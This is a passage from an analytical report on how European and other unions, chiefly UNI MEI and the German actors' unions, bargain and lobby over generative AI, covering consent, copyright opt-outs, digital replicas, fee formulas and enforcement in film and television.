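UNI MEI's statement omits the weapons ban, which matters little to a film union. Its omission of bias is more serious, since it refers only to "equity and fairness" in general. In *AI unplugged*, Paczyńska (2024) describes a 2021 play at London's Young Vic theatre in which the language model GPT-3 wrote scenes in front of the audience. The director found that it reliably cast a Middle Eastern actor as a terrorist, a rapist or a man with a backpack full of explosives. Paczyńska also lists digital casting tools among the systems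 that may count as high-risk under the AI Act. A performer rejected by such a tool needs the 2017 principles' rights to an explanation and a human review.

Just transition is also missing from the 2024 statement, but UNI MEI's European unions soon returned to it. In January 2025, union leaders from 16 countries met in Prague and agreed to map the skills gaps created by generative AI and set up training to address them, according to UNI Global Union's *Social Justice for workers behind the scenes* (2025). UNI Europa's *Just Transformation in Live Performance and Film & TV Production* (2025), the programme of a workshop that November, includes a session on "a fair and ethical use of generative AI", introduced by UNI MEI's secretariat. UNI MEI sets out its demands on copyright and consent in most detail in the joint letters.

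### Lobbying on the AI Act

The letters concern two EU laws. Under the 2019 Copyright Directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right. AI companies rely on this exception to train their models. The AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations and to publish a summary of their training content. Together the two laws create an opt-out system.

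UNI MEI and its partners want an opt-in. In July 2024 they wrote to newly elected members of the European Parliament that consent must be required for "any AI-related use" of creators' works and personal data (*Joint letter to Members of the European Parliament*, Federation of European Screen Directors). They added that none of their members had managed to reserve their rights efficiently in the five years since the directive. They also called the AI Act a "temporary fix", a phrase also used in a joint statement reported in Cineuropa's *Les organisations professionnelles publient une déclaration commune sur l'intelligence artificielle générative*. By June 2025 they were asking for explicit and informed authorisation from each author and performer before any training.

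On 30 July 2025 UNI MEI joined a much larger coalition of rightsholders (2025), including film producers, publishers and record companies, in rejecting the European Commission's measures for carrying out the AI Act. These included a code of practice for model providers and a template for summaries of training data. In the coalition's view, the template would not reveal most of the works companies had used. Joining made sense for UNI MEI, because a union has more influence in Brussels alongside the film producers than against them. But "rightsholder" is a convenient word for such a coalition because it can mean either the person who made a work or the company that controls it. In film these are usually different, and the statement leaves open which of them should give permission.

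The European Parliament has been receptive to the lobbying. On 10 March 2026 it adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). The resolution deals with the use of protected works without authorisation or payment, but it does not change the law. For now, a performer who wants to refuse has to rely on an opt-out or a contract.

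### Can a performer's consent be free?

UNI Global Union rejects individual consent as a basis for processing workers' data, and data protection authorities have argued that employees can rarely refuse an employer they depend on. Yet consent comes first among UNI MEI's demands. How far the two positions conflict depends on who is asking for consent.

The argument from dependence is weak when a novelist or composer turns down an AI company, because they lose a licence fee but keep their other work. The usual complaint about AI companies is that they never asked. The argument applies in full when a producer asks. UNI MEI and 13 other groups made this point in March 2026 in ECSA's *Joint letter to the European Parliament's CULT Committee* (2026). They wrote that weak bargaining power leads creators to accept "broad and open-ended clauses on AI", and that voice actors are under intense pressure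 to let companies train on their recordings and replace them with the results. A trade union analysis commissioned by UNI Europa, reported in Creatives Unite's *UNI report* (2025), describes a labour market in which a handful of streaming companies dictate conditions.

Consent to monitoring and consent to the use of a performance also have different legal effects. Ruling out consent as a justification makes it harder for an employer to defend monitoring. The need for consent is often the main obstacle to using a performance, and if unions gave up that requirement, a producer could rely on an old contract or a copyright exception instead. A union can therefore consistently reject consent as a justification for monitoring while requiring it before anybody copies a voice. Because a voice recording is personal data as well as a performance, the actor's signed consent should be necessary but never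 enough.

Collectively bargained minimum terms can protect performers in ways that an individual signature can't. An agreement can require a separate signature for each replica, a description of its use and a minimum fee, so that a nervous actor can't sign for less. The German film agreement, for example, bars producers from using a replica beyond the original project, according to UNI Global Union's *First collective agreement on the use of AI*. The June 2025 letter is compatible with such terms, but it doesn't let a union simply consent for everybody, because its signatories reject authorisation "on their behalf" unless the creator has expressly and knowingly transferred that power.

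Minimum terms resolve much of the tension, but they work badly during hiring. Suppose a dubbing studio auditions 20 actors and indicates that it would like to train a model on the winner's voice. All 20 have the right to refuse, but the 19 who don't get the part will never learn whether their answer affected the decision. A better clause would forbid the studio from raising the subject until it has signed a contract for the role, and from ending the contract because the actor refuses.

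Many creative workers are also self-employed, and competition law can treat common prices among the self-employed as a cartel. In the March 2026 letter, the signatories ask the EU to let these workers' associations publish recommendations on contracts and pay. Older contracts are another problem, because performers signed over their rights before generative AI existed. The signatories argue that such a transfer should not automatically cover AI uses, so a company that licenses an old film for training may need the consent of every author and performer concerned.

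This last demand could cost authors and performers money. Suppose a film has 60 of them, each 98 per cent likely to agree to a training licence. If they decide independently, the chance that all 60 will agree is only about 30 per cent, and one refusal would deprive the other 59 of their share of the fee.

### The broadcasters' case for contractual freedom

ACT, the trade association for Europe's commercial broadcasters and streaming services, published its *AI Principles for Audiovisual Media Services* on 16 June 2026. Its position on AI companies is close to UNI MEI's in that they should not use works without a licence. ACT also wants details that a short public summary would leave out, such as the web addresses a company copied from, whether access to them was restricted and whether the company's software recognised opt-outs.

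ACT disagrees with the unions about who should decide on licensing. Producers and broadcasters usually hold the audiovisual rights and bear the legal and financial risk, and ACT argues that they should license the work directly, voluntarily and on terms they negotiate themselves. It opposes collective licensing, in which one body grants permission for many rightsholders, because the industry depends on exclusive rights and large investments. The example of the 60 contributors shows why this argument is serious. A producer interviewed for the Visionary Analytics study added that copyright allows a company to recover its investment, pay wages and finance the next film.

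ACT's principles do not cover performers' consent or sharing licence fees with the people who made the work. Contractual freedom does little to protect a voice actor who needs to pay rent and often can't afford to refuse a contract. The EU's 2019 directive already limits that freedom to some extent by entitling authors and performers who license or transfer their rights to appropriate and proportionate remuneration. UNI MEI and its partners want AI licences to trigger that right.

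A reasonable bargain would treat the film and the person separately. The producer could license the film for training without each contributor's authorisation and pay contributors a share fixed by collective agreement, but nobody could build a replica of a performer without that performer's consent. UNI MEI would have to give up one of its June 2025 demands, individual authorisation for training, but its members would gain a claim to money that few of them could negotiate alone.

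ACT also treats every use of AI by a broadcaster as an editorial choice, and outside interference with that choice as interference with editorial independence. ACT makes this argument to regulators, particularly against rules that would require labels on AI-generated content. But a broadcaster could easily use it in wage talks to refuse to discuss a synthetic newsreader, on the grounds that the choice of voice is editorial. The union's best reply is that replacing a newsreader is also a staffing decision, and that the broadcaster's own employees are not outsiders.

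The two sides disagree more about labels. In 2023 UNI MEI and its partners rejected broad exceptions for artistic and satirical works, whereas ACT warns against blanket rules. Some of Visionary Analytics' interviewees thought it impractical to disclose every small effect. The creators' groups have since suggested a scale from fully generated to marginally manipulated, which would meet at least that objection.

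### What unions and employers have studied together

Employers and unions also meet in European social dialogue, where the tone is more cooperative. In early 2024 the two sides in live performance voted AI their top research topic, according to Paczyńska, who wrote the resulting paper. UNI Europa's *Live performance professionals address impact of Artificial Intelligence* describes a seminar in Warsaw that December, where over 40 people from 15 countries discussed AI. UNI Europa's media sector, the international federations of actors and musicians, and the employers' association Pearle organised the seminar. Two choreographers, a musician and a lighting engineer explained how they use AI, which the engineer uses for calculations. All four thought that AI could not yet replace the human part of their work, but that law and collective bargaining would have to protect that part.

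The main joint product for audiovisual work is a 2026 study by the research company Visionary Analytics. UNI Europa and ACT led the project with employers' associations in banking and telecoms, and the EU paid for it. The findings are useful in bargaining because a broadcaster can't easily dismiss research that its own association helped to commission.

Visionary Analytics cites Morgan Stanley's forecast that generative AI could cut film and television costs by up to 30 per cent, but found that such gains do not pass directly to workers. Technical and entry-level jobs are at higher risk, and losing them may hurt people from poorer and underrepresented groups most. Some radio stations already use AI for material that presenters used to read, and one based its synthetic voices on its own employees, which raised the question of whether it had needed their consent. The effects on creative work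 are more mixed. One interviewee said creative work sometimes takes longer with AI, because ideas that used to be too expensive are now worth trying.

The researchers expect jobs to change more often than they disappear, and their interviewees thought a human would always be part of the decisions. The interviews took place between July and October 2025, and generative AI has improved quickly since then. A union would be unwise to rely on that forecast and leave redundancy terms out of an agreement.

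Visionary Analytics also compared existing agreements and guidelines across the three industries. Those in film and television focus on copyright and digital replicas, and mainly demand consent, control and payment. Those in banking and telecoms deal more with recruitment, surveillance, retraining and human control. In November 2025, for example, UNI Europa and the telecoms employers updated a joint declaration that includes the human-in-command principle. This declaration would be a more useful model for production assistants whose jobs are about to disappear than a clause on digital replicas of actors.

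## Writing the demands into film and television agreements

German film unions have put several of UNI MEI's demands into a collective agreement for actors. On 10 February 2025 ver.di, a large service-sector union and UNI affiliate, and the actors' union BFFS announced a deal on generative AI with Produktionsallianz, the German producers' association. It took effect on 1 March as a supplement to the film industry's general collective agreement. UNI Global Union's *First collective agreement on the use of AI in film and TV* (2025) credits the two unions with the deal and does not claim that the federation took part in the talks.

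In January 2024 the unions initially wanted producers to forgo generative AI that would reduce the number of shooting days, ver.di (2024) reported after the fourth bargaining round. The producers resisted and asked for lower fees. A year later the producers' head of legal affairs, Wiebke Wiesner, said they had averted an "AI moratorium" and that other countries had needed months of strikes to get as far, according to Produktionsallianz's *Der KI-Tarifvertrag für die Film- und Fernsehbranche* (2025). The unions had settled for rules on when a producer must ask an actor and what the producer must pay.

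### What the German agreement covers

The agreement covers four uses of generative AI. Wolters Kluwer's *From Hollywood to Germany*, a two-part legal analysis, compares them with the 2023 contract of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union.

| Use | Example | When the actor must consent |
|---|---|---|
| Digital modification | Making an actor look 30 years younger | For material changes to age, build, appearance or voice; an email is enough |
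| Digital replica | Placing an actor in a scene they never filmed | Almost always |
| Partial digital embodiment | Putting an actor's face on a stunt double, or giving an actor a pianist's hands | Usually, but an actor may not refuse in bad faith when the scene is dangerous |
| Artificial performer | A new person blended from recordings of several actors | Only if acquaintances would recognise one of the actors |

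The agreement does not cover "conventional" AI. According to *Die Woche im Blick* (2025), in the law journal Betriebs-Berater, conventional AI includes tools that producers already used to recreate or alter voices and images, such as in post-production. The exclusion is risky for actors because a producer who has cloned voices with older software can call the next version conventional too. A union can test such a claim by asking whether the software learned from recordings and whether it produces new sound or images.

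### Consent and reuse

German copyright law and the right of personality already require a performer's consent for many of these uses, so the agreement mainly standardises how producers obtain it. An actor must agree to a replica's creation, copying, distribution and public showing, even if the producer builds it from old recordings. But the consent can be a paragraph in the ordinary cast contract, whereas SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract required a separate signature, according to the second part of Wolters Kluwer's *From Hollywood to Germany*. An actor who wants the part may therefore have little real chance to refuse.

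A producer does not need consent to use a replica if the actor cannot work, for example because of an injury, and the replica does not go significantly beyond the performance in the contract. Producers also do not need consent for changes that remain faithful to the script, customary editing, or altering lip movements for dubbing. However, the agreement always requires consent for turning a dark-skinned person into a light-skinned one, or the reverse, even if the change is faithful to the script.

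The limit on reuse is looser than the ban in UNI's summary. A producer can reuse a replica if the actor consents in a separate written agreement that names the production and role and sets a separate fee. As a rule, the producer must also hire the actor again for the new project, unless the actor is ill, busy or dead, or the two sides agree on compensation instead. An actor who has already signed up for a sequel can give this consent in the first contract. These conditions still protect actors well, since a studio can't build up a stock of replicas to reuse without their consent, but a negotiator who copied UNI's wording would be asking for more than the German unions won.

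UNI also reports that producers must be fully transparent about any generative AI they use on an actor's performance. In practice, actors learn the most when the producer needs their signature. A union that copies this clause should make sure the duty to disclose also covers the exempt uses, because an actor who isn't told about a "script-faithful" change can't dispute that it was faithful.

### Payment by fictitious shooting days

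The fee for a replica or a partial embodiment depends on "fictitious shooting days", the days the actor would have worked if they had played the scene in person. The producer estimates these in good faith from objective criteria such as the running time of the scene in the script. The pay is then based on the industry's general agreement. Days spent on scanning or motion capture count as real shooting days, as BFFS had demanded.

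The illustrative figures below assume an actor who earns €1,500 a day and a production that films five minutes of script a day, with fractions of a day counting towards the fee. The producer uses a replica in scenes that run for ten minutes in the script, but the audience sees or hears it for only four of those minutes.

| Method | Fictitious days | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the scenes in the script, as in the agreement | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 | €3,000 |
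| Screen time of the replica, which producers prefer | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 | €1,200 |

The method alone is worth €1,800 to this actor, and the parties agreed to keep it under review. But if the producer timed the same scenes at eight minutes, the fee under the agreement's method would fall to €2,400, so actors should ask for the timing and the assumed daily pace before they sign.

The producer often owes no extra fee for using a replica. None is due if the contract already pays the actor for the production and the replica does not significantly exceed the agreed performance. The same applies if the actor appears in the scene anyway, unless the replica plays a double or an additional role, such as the actor's twin. Producers and actors will argue over what "significantly" means. An actor with a six-day contract whose replica takes over one of those days has no claim to more money, but it is harder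 to say what happens if the replica adds a seventh day.

A lump-sum contract can also hide a pay cut. Under the German actors' pay agreement, *Tarifvertrag für Schauspielerinnen und Schauspieler*, an actor's basic pay divided by the number of shooting days may not fall below the fee for beginners. Suppose an actor gets €9,000 for six days, and the producer adds two fictitious days without raising the total. If those days count in the division, the actor's daily rate falls by a quarter, from €1,500 to €1,125, but an experienced actor's rate may still be above the beginners' fee.

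The crew receives nothing under the formula. If replicas let a production finish two days early, 40 crew members earning an average of €350 a day lose €28,000 in total, while the actor in the example receives €3,000. The unions' original demand to protect shooting days would have covered both groups.

### Netflix and the training of AI systems

BFFS also negotiated separate terms with Netflix in the *Ergänzung zu den Gemeinsamen Vergütungsregeln Serie / Film* (2025), which supplements a set of joint remuneration rules, an instrument of German copyright law for setting fair pay. ver.di also signed the original rules, but the supplement binds only Netflix and BFFS. It is stricter on replicas than the film agreement because Netflix needs the actor's express consent in a separate document each time. Netflix needs the same consent to create a synthetic actor by putting a performer's work into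 a prompt, if the performer is recognisable in the result.

The supplement is weakest on AI training. In clause B.IV, performers give Netflix whatever consent it needs to use their work to run, optimise and improve the quality of generative AI systems. The clause does not mention training but is broad enough to include it, and the supplement sets no fee for this use. Each actor's contract with the German producer must refer to the supplement, so actors who want the part seem to accept the clause along with the other terms.

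This is close to what BFFS had wanted to prevent. In *Mit uns*, an article from the summer of 2024, Heinrich Schafmeister argued that no actor should have to release material for purposes outside the production to be cast, and warned against forcing actors to serve as a "spare parts store" for virtual competitors. In April 2025, Schafmeister was one of the three BFFS officials named as signatories to the Netflix supplement.

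Schafmeister had doubted from the start that producers were the right people to bargain with over training. The article compares a trained model to a goulash made with a stolen pepper. The owner could only get the pepper back by having the whole pot destroyed, which is unlikely to happen. Schafmeister wanted legislation on blended performers instead. The supplement keeps the consent rules for recognisable copies, but a blended performer that resembles nobody in particular can still take an actor's next role, and the actor's own recordings may have helped improve the system that made it.

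A union can check whether actors must consent to AI use to get work by comparing contracts from a whole production. If the same AI clause appears in every contract, even those of actors nobody plans to replicate, consent has become a condition of employment. A better clause would let an actor strike out the paragraph on AI training and keep the role.

### When the agreement expires

The film agreement's initial term ran for 16 months, until 30 June 2026. BFFS had wanted a short term because the technology changes quickly, and the parties also agreed to evaluate the rules every six months. It is unclear whether the parties have since extended or replaced the agreement.

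A gap between agreements would matter more to actors than to most employees. Under German law, the terms of an expired collective agreement normally continue to apply until replaced, but generally not to people hired after the expiry date. Unlike permanent employees, actors sign a new contract for each production, so an actor cast in September 2026 could have no claim under an agreement that lapsed in June. The actor would still have the statutory right to refuse a replica, but could lose the payment formula. Unions elsewhere can avoid the problem with a clause that keeps the AI terms in force for new hires until the parties sign a new agreement.

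### The American and British agreements

The Writers Guild of America, which represents American screenwriters, went on strike for 148 days in 2023 with UNI's support. It won a rule that AI output is not literary material, because a machine is not a writer. Without this rule, a studio could generate a draft screenplay, hire a writer to improve it for the lower fee paid for a rewrite, and dispute the writer's credit. Under the rule, the studio must treat the writer as having started without a script.

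The 2023 contract also required studios to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-generated, and barred studios from making writers use AI. It did not ban training AI on writers' work; the guild only reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law already prohibited it. The contract ran until 1 May 2026.

An advantage of the status rule over the German formula is that nobody has to estimate what a human would have done. But the rule depends on disclosure, because a writer may not be able to tell whether a junior executive or a chatbot wrote a ten-page outline.

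SAG-AFTRA struck for about four months in the same year and won two terms that the German unions did not. Its contract required producers to notify the union and bargain in good faith before replacing a human with a synthetic performer, while the German agreement only acknowledges that AI may affect employment. American actors also secured the same residuals (payments for reruns and streaming) for a replica's performance as for their own.

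That contract expired on 30 June 2026, the same day as the German one. The tentative successor runs for four years, to June 2030, and raises minimum rates by 3 per cent a year, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Four years is a long time to keep AI terms fixed. The 2023 contract provided for meetings with each producer every six months, but these help only if the union can reopen clauses that no longer suit the AI tools in use.

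Film crews rarely have a performance to protect, so they needed different terms. In July 2023, IATSE published principles on AI that called for transparency and for fair pay when companies use members' work to train AI systems. In its 2024 contract with the Hollywood studios, which runs until 31 July 2027, IATSE won a rule that no employee has to write AI prompts in a way that displaces another covered employee. UNI MEI sent a message of support in March 2024, but IATSE negotiated the terms.

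The rule gives a set designer grounds to refuse to generate sketches that would put the film's illustrator out of work. It is much weaker if the studio never hires an illustrator for the next film, because no identifiable person has been displaced. To make the rule work, a union would need to get each department's usual staffing in writing before production starts.

British performers obtained their deal later, in November 2026, when their union, Equity, secured what it called the first collective AI protections in UK film and television, according to C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers*. Equity had prepared with an indicative ballot in December 2025, in which more than 99 per cent of those who voted said they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure such protections. Refusing scans is a shrewd form of pressure, because a production can go on filming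 without them but can't easily build good replicas later.

### Finding out whether a producer complies

Enforcing AI clauses can be slow, as journalists at Politico found. Their union, the PEN Guild, had a contract that required 60 days' notice and bargaining before the company introduced AI that materially affected their work. In 2024 Politico published AI-generated live summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate without giving that notice. The union won its case before an arbitrator in November 2025, about 15 months after the convention, even though it could cite a specific notice period and its members could read the summaries on Politico's website.

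Actors and crews often lack that second advantage. A replica is fairly easy to detect if the union can compare the finished film with the daily call sheets, which list who had to be on set. If an actor appears in a scene shot on a day they were not called, the figure on screen is either a replica or a double. Call sheets don't reveal an altered voice, or recordings that a company feeds into a model after the film is finished. For those uses, the producer would have to keep a list of the generative tools used on each production and the material put into them, and let the union inspect it.

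Even if it is well enforced, the German agreement applies only to the companies and actors bound by it. These are normally members of the producers' association, Produktionsallianz, which has about 375 member companies, and members of the unions. Other actors can ask for a contract clause adopting the agreement's terms, but an employer outside the association has no duty to accept it. Dubbing actors depend on separate remuneration rules from December 2023, and the AI supplement to those rules published by BFFS (2026) applies only between BFFS and Netflix.

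Crews are the largest group that the German AI rules do not cover. In 2024 Schafmeister ruled out an agreement that covered AI for actors alone, because "the boat would have a hole", though the article allowed for different solutions in front of and behind the camera. The unions nevertheless signed an agreement for actors first. They intend to use it as a basis for negotiations on crews, starting with a joint study of how generative AI affects work behind the scenes.

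The study will be most useful in bargaining if it records shooting days, crew sizes and post-production hours on comparable films made before and after AI tools came into use. Smaller budgets also shrink crews, so without the earlier figures a producer can blame the budget for every lost job.
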